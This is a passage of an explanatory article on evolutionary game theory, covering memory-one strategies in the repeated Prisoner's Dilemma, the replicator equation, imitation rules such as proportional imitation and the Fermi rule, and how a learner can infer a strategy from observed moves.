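# Cultural and genetic transmission of strategies in evolutionary games when strategies cannot be observed

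## Games, strategies and populations

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread through a population when each one's success depends on what others do. The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price developed it in the early 1970s to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight with full force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), economists, sociologists and anthropologists have since used it to study how beliefs and norms change. Most of its models assume that a successful strategy passes whole from one individual to another, as a gene does. But someone who learns by watching others sees only what they did, not their whole strategy.

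Suppose Alice and Bob have dealt with each other fifty times. Each time, each of them could give up a little to help the other, or refuse, and both have always helped. Carol has watched every round and wants to behave as they do. Alice and Bob may help no matter what, do whatever the other did last time, or help until the first refusal and then stop for good. Game theorists call these strategies AllC (for "always cooperate"), Tit-for-Tat and Grim. Since nobody has ever refused, all three lead to the same fifty rounds, and Carol could not tell them apart by watching more rounds like these.

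### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A move is what a player does in one round: cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the game that Alice and Bob are playing, a cooperator pays a cost *c* and the other player gains a benefit of 1, where *c* lies between 0 and 1. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Each player's payoff in a round is then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
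| **You defect** | 1 | 0 |

A player gets *c* more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Yet two players who both defect get 0 each, which is less than the 1 − *c* each would get if both cooperated. Many papers call this form of the Prisoner's Dilemma the donation game. The general Prisoner's Dilemma has four payoffs ranked in the same order, but the gain from defecting may depend on the other player's move. The benefit can be set to 1 without loss of generality, since only the ratio of cost to benefit matters. If *c* is 0.2, helping costs the giver a fifth of what the receiver gains.

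When a game is repeated, a defection today can bring a defection in return tomorrow. In a single round, choosing a strategy is the same as choosing a move, but in a repeated game a strategy is what Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, call a "complete plan of action". It fixes a move after every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. Alice's strategy therefore covers what she would do if Bob refused to help, even if he never refuses.

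The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of rounds a player looks back. Looking back one round, a player can find four situations (both players cooperated, both defected, only the player cooperated, or only the opponent did). A rule must assign C or D to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Looking back two rounds gives 16 situations and 65,536 rules, and looking back three gives more than 10¹⁹ rules.

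### Memory-one strategies

Most theorists stop at one round. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write a memory-one strategy as four digits in the order [CC, CD, DC, DD], with the player's own last move first in each pair. A 1 means "cooperate next" and a 0 means "defect next". Five of the sixteen have names that come up constantly:

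| Strategy | Digits | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | [0, 0, 0, 0] | Defect whatever happened |
| AllC | [1, 1, 1, 1] | Cooperate whatever happened |
| Tit-for-Tat | [1, 0, 1, 0] | Repeat the other player's last move |
| Grim | [1, 0, 0, 0] | Cooperate only if both cooperated last round |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | [1, 0, 0, 1] | Keep your last move if it paid 1 or 1 − *c*; change it if it paid 0 or −*c* |

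The second digit of Tit-for-Tat is 0, so if Alice plays Tit-for-Tat and she cooperated while Bob defected, she defects next. The four digits don't include the opening move, which needs to be stated separately when a game is short. Tit-for-Tat traditionally opens with C, as it did when it scored the most points in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament. Some papers call Win-Stay-Lose-Shift "Pavlov".

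Restricting memory to one round is partly a matter of convenience. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives the usual reasons: the strategies are few and easy to interpret, and their payoffs are quick to compute. But the restriction excludes some natural behaviour. For example, Tit-for-Two-Tats, which forgives a single defection and retaliates only after two in a row, is not among the sixteen strategies.

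### What one mistake does

An implementation error occurs when a player makes the opposite of the intended move, for example by pressing the wrong button or by trying to help and failing. If this happens with a small probability ε, a Tit-for-Tat player behaves as if its four digits were [1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε]. Szabó and Fáth distinguish this from a perception error, in which a player makes the intended move but the other player misreads it, so the two have different records of the game.

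Here is what a single implementation error does to two pairs who have been cooperating. Alice slips in round 2, and nobody slips again.

| Round | Two Tit-for-Tat players (Alice, Bob) | Two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D (slip), C | D (slip), C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

Under Tit-for-Tat, Bob responds to Alice's mistaken defection by defecting in round 3, while Alice, copying Bob's last move, cooperates. In round 4 Alice defects in response, and Bob cooperates. They keep alternating like this until one of them makes another mistake. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until a third mistake.

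Kim and colleagues calculate that, over a very long game, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds. The average payoff is (1 − *c*)/2, half of what steady cooperation would bring. Making errors rarer does not raise this average, because it lengthens the periods of high and low payoffs alike.

Two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players return to mutual cooperation two rounds after a slip. If Alice defects by mistake, she earns 1, a win, so she stays with D. Bob earns −*c*, so he shifts to D. In the next round both earn 0, so both shift back to C. Each slip causes one round of mutual defection, and since either player may slip, mutual defection occurs in only about 2ε of all rounds.

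Grim differs from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift only in the last digit, but it cooperates far less with itself when players make errors. After either of two Grim players defects by mistake, both keep defecting. In the textbook version, Grim Trigger, they never cooperate again. In the memory-one version, they resume cooperation only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens with probability ε². A pair of Grim players therefore cooperates together in only about ε/2 of all rounds. Without errors, the same pair could cooperate forever. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), only three of the sixteen strategies cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare but present: AllC, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and [1, 1, 1, 0], which defects only after both players have defected.

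Errors also make the long-run average payoff well defined. Whatever the first move, errors eventually lead a pair of players through all four situations, so the proportion of time they spend in each depends only on the two strategies and ε. The average payoff to a player of S against a player of T, written π(S | T), is the sum of the payoffs in the table weighted by these proportions.

### Populations and evolutionary stability

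In evolutionary game theory, a population is a large number of individuals who each have a strategy and meet at random. Its state is the share of individuals using each strategy, say 70 per cent Tit-for-Tat and 30 per cent AllD. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024) describes the two time scales in models of this kind. On the short time scale, strategies stay fixed while pairs play their repeated games. On the long one, the payoffs from those games change how many individuals use each strategy.

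Which strategies can last? Call the strategy that nearly everyone uses the resident. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as a resident that no rare alternative can displace. In symbols, S is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

1. π(S | S) > π(J | S), or
2. π(S | S) = π(J | S) and π(S | J) > π(J | J).

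When J is rare, almost every game is against S, so the first condition compares how well S and J do against S. The second condition applies when they do equally well against S. The occasional games against J then determine which strategy does better overall, and S must do better than J in those games.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, D is an ESS by the first condition, since a defector among defectors earns 0 and a cooperator among them earns −*c*. In the repeated game, an AllD player who meets Win-Stay-Lose-Shift earns 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of one half, because the opponent switches between C and D. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players earn almost 1 − *c* from each other, so they resist invasion by AllD when *c* is below one half. Kim and colleagues found that in this range no other memory-one strategy does better against them either.

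In a world without errors, Tit-for-Tat and AllC are tied. Everyone cooperates, so every payoff is 1 − *c*, and both conditions fail because each requires one payoff to be greater than another. Neither strategy can resist the other, and their shares change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. The tie has the same cause as Carol's difficulty, since two strategies that lead to the same moves earn the same payoffs. Errors break the tie in favour of AllC, whose players earn nearly 1 − *c* against Tit-for-Tat, while Tit-for-Tat players earn half that against each other because they retaliate after errors.

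### The replicator equation

An ESS is a static idea. It identifies a resting place without describing how a population moves. For that, Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, proposed what later authors named the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and *f̄* is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below, in proportion to the gap. The factor *x*ᵢ appears because growth comes from existing users, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, however high its payoff would be.

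In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, if a share *x* of the population cooperates, cooperators earn *x* − *c*, defectors earn *x*, and the average is *x*(1 − *c*). Cooperators earn *c*(1 − *x*) less than the average, so under the replicator equation their share changes at the rate −*cx*(1 − *x*). This rate is negative whenever both strategies are present, so cooperation dies out.

In repeated games, the outcome depends on which strategies are available. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied this in finite populations, where chance plays a part and mutation occasionally introduces new strategies. They first allowed only strategies that respond to the other player's last move. In a population of 100, Tit-for-Tat could replace AllD, AllC could replace Tit-for-Tat, and AllD could then replace AllC, restarting the cycle.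 The population spent 61.9 per cent of its time at AllD, since a lone Tit-for-Tat player has no advantage among defectors and needs a second one to cooperate with.

In runs that allowed all sixteen memory-one strategies, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common when the cost of cooperation was low, at 26.0 per cent against 10.9 per cent for AllD. When the cost was high, AllD was more common than Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. In each run, an individual adopting a strategy acquired all of its digits at once.

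### Two ways to acquire a strategy

Under genetic transmission, offspring inherit the parent's whole strategy, apart from rare mutation. Under cultural transmission, an individual learns its strategy from others during its life.

Evolutionary game theory has long treated genetic and cultural transmission as interchangeable. Taylor and Jonker derived their equation for individuals whose offspring use the parent's strategy, but allowed that strategies might also spread because people switch to whatever is doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is deliberately vague about which kind of evolution it means because, at this level of abstraction, "it makes little difference". There is a good argument for this, since a simple rule of imitating people with higher payoffs leads to the same equation. But that rule requires imitators to copy another person's strategy, which nobody can see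 in a repeated game. Kim and colleagues start from this problem, treating a strategy as a decision rule "hidden from the observer".

A learner who sees behaviour but not the rule behind it may learn only part of that rule. Carol has seen what Alice and Bob do after mutual cooperation, which gives her the first of the four digits in their strategy. She needs the other three to play, so they must come from somewhere else.

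## Genetic inheritance, imitation and the replicator equation

A child who inherited Alice's strategy would receive even the digits Alice has never used, because cells copy DNA whether or not it ever has a visible effect. By contrast, Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, describes learning from others as indirect, in that one person acts in public and another sees the act, interprets it and may later do something similar.

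Genes come only from parents, but a person can learn from almost anyone. Transmission is called vertical when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other adults, and horizontal when people of the same generation learn from each other. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, give the example of traditional hunters, who may learn from their parents to share the catch and from fellow hunters how to make a good arrow. Influence can also run both ways. Nettle imagines two colleagues who keep correcting each other's version of a theory, until neither is the other's ancestor in any useful sense. This difficulty doesn't arise in models of imitation in games, because at each step one individual copies another and the copied individual is unaffected.

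Success also means different things in genetic and cultural transmission. A gene spreads when its carriers have more offspring. A learned behaviour can spread in the same way, if it helps people have more children and they teach it to those children. But it can also spread by attracting imitators, and can become common this way even if it leaves people with fewer children. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, calls spread through extra children Cultural Selection 1 and spread through extra learners Cultural Selection 2. Under Cultural Selection 1, if people copy their peers without favouring one behaviour over another, a cultural model and a genetic one predict change in the same direction, though perhaps of a different size.

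### The Price equation

George Price, who developed evolutionary game theory with Maynard Smith, also devised an equation that separates the effect of success from the effect of inexact copying. El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, proposed it as a general framework for culture, and Nettle uses it to compare culture with genes. Take a group of role models and the people who learn from them. Let *z* be a role model's value of some trait, and let *w* be the number of learners who take after that person. Then

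$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

On the left, *w̄* is the average number of learners per role model, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the trait's average from role models to learners. The covariance is positive when people with high trait values attract more learners. The remaining term, which Nettle calls average transmission, measures how far learners differ from their role models, with more weight on role models who have more learners.

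Suppose that two of four adults help others (*z* = 1) and two do not (*z* = 0). Each helper attracts three learners and each non-helper attracts one, so *w̄* is 2 and the covariance is 0.5. If all eight learners copy faithfully, six help and the share of helpers rises from a half to three quarters. If two of the helpers' six learners instead misunderstand what they saw and do not help, the transmission term is −0.5. This cancels the covariance, so helpers remain half the population even though each attracts three times as many learners as a non-helper.

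The equation is an identity, so it cannot predict the next generation, but it shows where a change came from. In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA accurately and mutations aren't biased towards what is useful. In culture it can be far from zero, because people forget, simplify and improve what they learn, often in the same direction. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. Songs grew more predictable when learners preferred teachers with predictable songs, but also when learners chose teachers at random and forgot some of the surprising notes. The same happened even when learners preferred teachers with *un*predictable songs but forgot enough of the surprising notes. The three curves look almost identical, so a trend alone is poor evidence that success drove it.

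Experiments suggest that the transmission term is large. In a transmission chain, each participant hears a story and retells it to the next. Everyone has exactly one learner, so nobody is more successful than anyone else, yet Nettle reports that the stories change substantially and in consistent directions.

Nettle also uses the equation to work out when cultural success raises genetic fitness. The trait *g* is now the extent to which a person does whatever leads to more surviving children in the current environment, and *w* is still the number of learners. The covariance equals the variance of *g* multiplied by the slope of *w* on *g*, which measures how strongly learners prefer people with a high *g*. The slope is positive if people tend to imitate those who survive, prosper and gain status in ways that also help them to raise children. Cultural selection then increases the average number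 of children, unless biased transmission outweighs it. The slope is negative if the people others most want to imitate have few children, as may happen where a prestigious career competes with a family. Cultural selection then lowers the average, which is one proposed explanation for the historical shift to small families.

The transmission term can raise genetic fitness too. If evolution has given people a bias towards practices that benefited their ancestors, they will alter what they learn to be more like those practices. Nettle argues that earlier genetic selection on the mind is responsible for these gains, and that culture is only the intermediary.

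For strategies in games, the transmission term measures what learners get wrong or fill in for themselves. Exact copying is the assumption that every learner obtains the role model's entire strategy, which makes this term zero. If Carol instead copies the one digit she has seen and fills in the other three from her own habits, the term is zero only by chance.

### Learning from a partner can favour cooperation

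Even with perfect copying, it matters whom people learn from. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, studied a very large population in which everyone is either a cooperator or a defector. Each child copies its parent with probability *v* and a random adult otherwise. The young then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, and their payoffs affect how many children they have. During the same stage of life, each may also copy a peer, who is their partner in the game with probability α and a random member of the population otherwise. An attempt to copy a different behaviour succeeds with probability *T*.

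If children simply inherited the behaviour and nobody copied anyone, cooperators would die out, as they do under the replicator equation. With copying, and with the benefit of cooperation set to 1, Cohen and colleagues found that cooperation takes over from any starting share when

$$c < \frac{\alpha T}{1 - T}$$

as long as parents have at least some influence on their children.

To see why, suppose Dana is one of very few cooperators and her partner, Erik, is a defector. Dana pays a cost *c* and Erik gains a benefit of 1. With probability *T*, Dana copies a defector, and her cost then reduces the number of children born to a defector. With probability α*T*, Erik copies Dana, and his benefit then increases the number of children born to a cooperator. On average, cooperators therefore bear a cost of *c*(1 − *T*) and receive a benefit of α*T* per meeting, and they become more common when the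 benefit is larger. If α and *T* are both one half, cooperation spreads whenever *c* is less than one half.

The result depends on people copying those they have just helped or been helped by. If α is zero, the size of the benefit does not matter, and cooperation can spread only if people copy cooperators more readily than defectors. Living close together is enough to produce some association between interaction and copying. Cohen and colleagues simulated a grid of 10,000 sites where individuals played with their neighbours and also copied them. With eight neighbours each, the chance of copying the partner was about one in eight, and the formula with α = 1/8 predicted fairly well when cooperation would evolve.

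However, the association may not last. When Cohen and colleagues let α evolve in a population where cooperators and defectors coexisted, genes that reduced it spread, and cooperation declined towards zero. Micheletti cites earlier models in which altruism evolves more easily or less easily under cultural transmission than under genetic transmission, depending on who learns from whom.

Cohen and colleagues could safely assume exact copying because each individual in their model always cooperates or always defects, so an imitator can learn another individual's whole strategy by watching one round.

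### The best way to imitate

In the models that lead to the replicator equation, people also compare payoffs and tend to copy those who do better. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked which of the many ways of doing this a person with very little information should choose.

In Schlag's model, each individual repeatedly chooses an action, such as visiting a particular restaurant or using a particular technology, from a fixed list and receives a payoff that depends partly on chance. Between rounds, each individual observes one other person's latest action and payoff. Nobody remembers earlier rounds or knows the average payoff of any action. They know only that payoffs lie between a lowest value *L* and a highest value *H*. A rule for choosing the next action can therefore use only the latest actions and payoffs of the two people.

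Schlag calls a rule improving if it never lowers expected payoffs, whatever the payoff of each action and however many people currently use it. Never switching meets this definition because it leaves payoffs unchanged. An improving rule cannot have people switch to an action they have not just observed, because that action might be the worst one available. So anyone who follows an improving rule either keeps their current action or imitates.

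Schlag shows that the obvious imitation rule, copying anyone who did better, is not improving, because a single payoff may owe more to luck than to the action. Suppose that one restaurant is always worth 0.2, and another is worth 1 on 40 per cent of evenings and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.4. When customers of the two restaurants meet, the unreliable restaurant's customer has had a bad evening in 60 per cent of cases and switches to the reliable one. The reliable restaurant's customer switches in the other 40 per cent. If everyone uses this rule, a large population ends up at the reliable restaurant, which is worse on average.

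Schlag's main theorem is that an imitative rule is improving only if it responds linearly to payoffs. That is, when two people who use different actions observe each other, the probability that the one with the lower payoff switches, minus the probability that the one with the higher payoff switches, must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs.

Suppose that one action always yields a payoff of 0.4, while a gamble yields 0.3 three times out of four and 0.7 the rest of the time. Both average 0.4. A tiny change in the odds would make either of them the better choice, so an improving rule has to be exactly neutral between them. The gamble looks worse by 0.1 three times out of four and better by 0.3 the rest of the time, so the two influences balance only if a gap of 0.3 has three times the effect of a gap of 0.1. The same reasoning works for any other pair of gaps, so the effect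 must be proportional to the gap.

A steeper line makes payoffs improve faster, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the slope can be at most 1/(*H* − *L*). Several rules reach this slope. Schlag prefers the one he calls proportional imitation, in which people never copy someone who did worse, and copy someone who did better with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by *H* − *L*. Of these rules, it makes people switch least often and causes the least variation in the population's average payoff. In the restaurant example, when customers of the two restaurants meet, the reliable restaurant's customer switches with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the unreliable restaurant's customer switches with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The difference, 0.2, equals the difference between the restaurants' average payoffs.

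In an earlier paper of the same title, Schlag (1994) arrived at the same rule for people who play a game against random opponents. He also described another rule that improves payoffs just as fast and doesn't require knowing the other person's payoff. People who follow it copy whoever they observe with a probability that depends only on the gap between their own payoff and the maximum, so they rarely switch unless that gap is large.

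The strength of this argument for proportional imitation depends on whether Schlag's demand is reasonable. He wants a rule that does no harm in any environment, which suits someone who knows nothing about the environment. Someone who knew the average payoffs would do best to copy anyone with a higher average. The rule has weaker support as a description of behaviour. Schlag mentions an experiment by Malawski in which more than 30 per cent of individuals switched to actions other than the one they had just observed, although a later informal look at the data suggested that payoff differences did influence switching. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses proportional imitation to explain how political behaviour spreads, but acknowledges that the studies it cites do not test the rule.

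### From imitation to the replicator equation

Now let everyone in a large population imitate. From time to time, each individual compares payoffs with a random member of the population. Write *g*ⱼᵢ for the probability that someone who uses strategy *j* switches after meeting someone who uses *i*. A comparison of this kind happens with probability *x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ, because the person revising must use *j* and the person observed must use *i*. The share of *i* grows through switches from other strategies and shrinks through switches to them:

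$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j x_i x_j\,(g_{ji} - g_{ij})$$

Under proportional imitation, *g*ⱼᵢ is *k*(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ) when *i* earns more and zero otherwise, where *k* is a constant. If *i* earns more than *j*, then *g*ᵢⱼ is zero and the bracket equals *k*(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ). If *i* earns less, then *g*ⱼᵢ is zero and the bracket is −*k*(*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵢ), which is the same thing. So in every case

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = k\,x_i \sum_j x_j\,(f_i - f_j) = k\,x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

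The last step holds because the shares add up to 1 and the sum of the *x*ⱼ*f*ⱼ is the average payoff. The result is the replicator equation, and *k* affects only how fast the shares change. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperators falls at the rate *kcx*(1 − *x*), as it did when strategies passed from parent to child. The factor *x*ᵢ came from existing users having offspring in that case, and here it is the chance of meeting an existing user to copy.

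Individuals don't need to know average payoffs for imitation to lead to the replicator equation. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a simple derivation in which each individual plays one game against a random opponent and then compares that payoff with someone else's. Luck makes individual switches erratic, but in a very large population only the average payoffs matter, because the switching rule is linear and the average of the payoff differences equals the difference between the average payoffs. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016) uses the same property. With a linear rule, a single game before each revision is enough, so a model doesn't need separate time scales for playing games and revising strategies.

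The correspondence between imitation and inheritance is less exact in finite populations. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, compared two processes. In the first, known to biologists as the Moran process, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness here is a baseline plus the payoff from the game. In the other, a random individual compares payoffs with another and copies it with probability

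$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{2}\cdot\frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{own}}}{\text{largest possible gap}}$$

where *w* now measures how much payoffs matter. As the population grows, this imitation process approaches the standard replicator equation. The Moran process approaches an adjusted version, which divides the rate of change by the baseline plus the average payoff. The division changes the speed and leaves the resting points where they were.

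When two populations affect each other, the speed at which each one changes matters. Traulsen and colleagues studied a game between males, who can be faithful or not, and females, who can insist on a long courtship or not. Each type does well only while a particular type is common in the other sex. In infinite populations, the shares circle forever around an even mix under the standard equation and converge to it under the adjusted equation. In finite populations, imitation leads the shares away from the even mix at any size, while the Moran process does so only below a critical size. Two populations of unequal size need a separate derivation, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives for citizens who may break a rule and inspectors who may check them.

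Reproduction and imitation can also lead to different outcomes within a single population. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) compares models of the two by the probability that a single newcomer takes over. Only one pair of processes gives the same probability for every game and every strength of selection. The claim that it makes little difference whether strategies spread by reproduction or imitation therefore holds for one large population with a linear rule, but not in general, even when imitators copy strategies perfectly.

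### Other ways to compare payoffs

Many models use the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from physics. A learner copies the other's strategy with probability

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{own}})}}$$

where β measures how sensitive learners are to payoffs. If β is zero, they copy half the time regardless of payoffs. If it is very large, they almost always copy someone who did better and almost never copy someone who did worse. For moderate values, people sometimes copy those who are doing worse, which is a reasonable way to represent mistakes.

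The rate of change depends on the difference between the chances of switching in the two directions. For the Fermi rule, this difference is tanh(β × gap/2), as *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) sets out. It rises almost in proportion to small gaps and then levels off near 1. The table gives the difference for three payoff gaps, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1:

| Payoff gap | Proportional imitation | Fermi rule, β = 10 | Always copy the higher payoff |
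|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |

If there are only two strategies and people compare average payoffs, the Fermi rule changes how fast the shares move but not their direction. With three strategies it can change the direction. Suppose that half the population earns 0.8, a fifth earns 0.6 and the rest earn nothing, so that the average is 0.52. Under the replicator equation, the strategy that earns 0.6 grows because it is above average. Under the Fermi rule with β = 10, it shrinks. It gains users from the poorest group almost as fast as the rule allows, but it loses more to the largest group, because a payoff gap of 0.2 already has about three quarters of the maximum effect.

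Some results still hold when the rule changes. Under the Fermi rule with average payoffs, strategies that earn more still have higher growth rates. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* calls dynamics payoff-monotone if they have this property and absent strategies stay absent. All such dynamics have the same mixed equilibria, where every strategy earns the same payoff, but conclusions about where a population ends up in the long run do not automatically carry over.

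A cruder rule breaks even this link. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov 2019) studies people who observe one other person and copy that person if they earned more in the latest game, however small the difference. This rule fails in games for the same reason it failed for restaurants. In one example, the first strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against the second, and the second always earns 3. When 40 per cent of the population use the first strategy, it averages 4 and should spread. But 60 per cent of its users have just earned 0 and will switch if they observe someone who earned 3, so its share falls. It grows only when more than half the population use it, whereas under the replicator equation it needs only more than 30 per cent.

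In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the rule still eliminates cooperation, but it ignores the size of the cost of cooperating, *c*. If half the population cooperate and *c* is 0.01, cooperation declines about fifty times as fast as under proportional imitation, because a person who earns 0.01 less than another switches as readily as one who earns much less. Loginov proves that the rule always eliminates a strategy that does worse than some other single strategy whatever the opponent does. The rule also preserves a resident strategy that earns strictly more against itself than any newcomer earns against it. If the game has only two possible payoffs, the rule gives the same dynamics as the replicator equation, except for their speed.

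### Learning with little memory of payoffs

These models all assume that learners can compare payoffs and copy strategies exactly. Both are easy in Schlag's setting, because a strategy is just an action that people observe, and each round yields one payoff. In a repeated game, the payoff of a strategy is an average over many rounds and partners, and a learner may not know it.

People may not even be able to see each other's payoffs. Molleman and colleagues point out that newcomers in particular may find payoffs hard to judge, and that imitating the majority is then a sensible alternative. In a population that plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation disappears if people learn only from payoffs. If they follow the majority often enough, however, a population of mostly cooperators stays that way, because a defector's higher payoff no longer attracts enough imitators. But following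 the majority also makes it harder for cooperation to spread when few people cooperate, and Molleman and colleagues conclude that it hinders the evolution of cooperation overall in populations divided into groups.

In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe studied learners who can see payoffs but remember very few of them. They noticed an inconsistency in earlier models, whose players remember only the last round when they choose a move but know everyone's average payoff over all rounds and partners when they choose whom to imitate.

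In their model, 100 players meet in pairs for a repeated donation game, and after each round another follows with probability δ. Each player has a probability of cooperating in the first round, a probability *p* of cooperating after the other cooperated, and a probability *q* of cooperating after the other defected. For AllD, all three are zero. Generous Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating, always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, with *q* measuring its generosity. From time to time a player either compares payoffs with a role model and copies its strategy according to the Fermi rule or, rarely, tries a random new strategy. The two compare their average payoffs over all games if they have full payoff memory, and only their payoffs from the very last round if memory is limited.

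How generous can a cooperative population be before a lone defector does better? Let everyone else use Generous Tit-for-Tat. They cooperate with each other and earn 1 − *c* per round. The defector gains 1 in the opening round and, in each later round, gains 1 with probability *q*. Its average payoff is 1 − δ + δ*q*. With full memory and strong selection in a large population, cooperation is stable when this is less than 1 − *c*, which means

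$$q < 1 - \frac{c}{\delta}$$

With limited memory, the defector's last payoff was either 1, which beats 1 − *c*, or 0, which does not. What matters now is which of these happens more often. The defector's last payoff was 1 with probability 1 − δ + δ*q*, and cooperation is stable when this is below one half:

$$q < 1 - \frac{1}{2\delta}$$

The condition no longer depends on the cost. When games are long (δ close to 1) and *c* is 0.1, cooperators with full memory can forgive up to 90 per cent of defections, while cooperators with limited memory can forgive fewer than half. In a generous population, defectors often get lucky in the last round, and learners with limited memory mistake that luck for a better strategy.

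Simulations with δ = 0.999 agreed with this analysis. When the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, players cooperated 52 per cent of the time with full memory and 37 per cent with limited memory. When the benefit was ten times the cost, the figures were 98 and 51 per cent. In both cases the population moved between periods of defection and periods of conditional cooperation, and memory affected how long each lasted. At the higher benefit, a population of defectors resisted an average of 159 new strategies with full memory, and 798 with limited memory, before a more cooperative strategy replaced it. The same pattern appeared when Glynatsi and colleagues allowed strategies that also respond to a player's own last move.

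Part of this effect comes from the Fermi rule. The last round's payoff is a noisy but unbiased measure of the normalised average payoff for the whole game. Under the linear rule of Traulsen and colleagues, the chance of switching would therefore be the same on average with either measure, and limited memory would not be a handicap. The Fermi rule is almost linear when selection is weak, and Glynatsi and colleagues found similar cooperation with full and limited memory in that case. Stronger selection, which makes learners react more sharply to payoffs, increased cooperation when players had full memory and reduced it when they had limited memory.

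Most of the difference from full memory disappears if learners remember slightly more. Suppose they remember two payoffs, either from the last two rounds with one partner or from the last round with each of two partners. If the benefit is more than twice the cost, a defector earns more than a cooperator only if it received the benefit both times, which happens with probability *q*² in a long game. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as *q*² is below one half, or *q* is below about 0.71. In the simulations, players who remembered two or more payoffs cooperated nearly as much as those with full memory. Remembering the average payoff from one whole game with a single partner gives the same limit on generosity as full memory.

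So learners can manage with rough comparisons of payoffs. But the study still assumes exact copying, which Glynatsi and colleagues concede is "less innocuous than it may appear" for repeated games. Even if Carol remembered every payoff that Alice ever earned, she might still not know what Alice does after a defection.

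## What an agent's moves reveal about its strategy

Carol has seen Alice respond to only one situation, mutual cooperation. Game theorists use the term "path of play" for the situations that arise when two strategies play each other, and Carol has not seen how Alice responds off that path.

An observer may fail to learn a player's strategy because some situations never arise, or arise so rarely that the observer misses them. The player's moves may also depend on so much of the past that no feasible record covers all the possibilities.

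### Strategies that produce the same moves

Let *H* be the set of histories after which an observer has seen a player choose a move. Two strategies S and S′ are observationally equivalent on *H* if

$$S(h) = S'(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } H$$

Two strategies are equivalent on a record if they prescribe the same move in every situation it contains, so equivalence depends on the record as well as on the strategies. AllC, Tit-for-Tat and Grim are equivalent on Carol's fifty rounds. If Bob defected once, Alice would cooperate in the next round under AllC and defect under the other two. Carol would need one more round to distinguish Tit-for-Tat from Grim. If Bob cooperates while Alice is retaliating, she then returns to cooperating under Tit-for-Tat but keeps defecting under Grim.

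AllC, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift all prescribe cooperation until somebody defects, so only the rounds after a defection help to tell them apart. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against the chatbot GPT-5.2 or against each other. Rounds after a defection made up 46.5 per cent of the total when people played the chatbot without exchanging messages. When people and chatbot could exchange messages, people cooperated far more, and the share fell to about 16 per cent.

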